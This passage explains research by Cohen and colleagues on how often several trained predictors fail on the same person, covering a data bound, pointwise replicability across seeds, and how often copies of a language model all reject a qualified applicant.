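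Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any training method needs an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the chance of a joint failure down to γ.

They also identify a condition under which new seeds do help. A training method is pointwise replicable if, with the same seed, two different datasets almost always lead to the same answer about any given person. If the answers differ with probability at most ρ, and a single predictor misjudges the person with probability q below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets:

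P(all k predictors are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 10%, ρ = 0.0001 and five predictors, the bound is about 0.04% on at least 99% of datasets. A method that is consistent across datasets produces variety across seeds because, if the dataset hardly affects the answer, the seed must account for most of the errors. Each new seed therefore gives another chance of a correct answer.

Replicability requires a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues recommend collecting more data and giving each predictor a separate part of it, unless a vendor wants replicability for other reasons.

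Copies of a language model have less room to differ than these predictors do, because they share the training data and the training seed and differ only in their token draws. How often they all reject the same person still depends on how likely the model is to reject that person on each draw. Five copies all reject a qualified applicant 3% of the time if the chance of rejection on each draw is 50%, but 77% of the time if training has left the model 95% likely to reject them.
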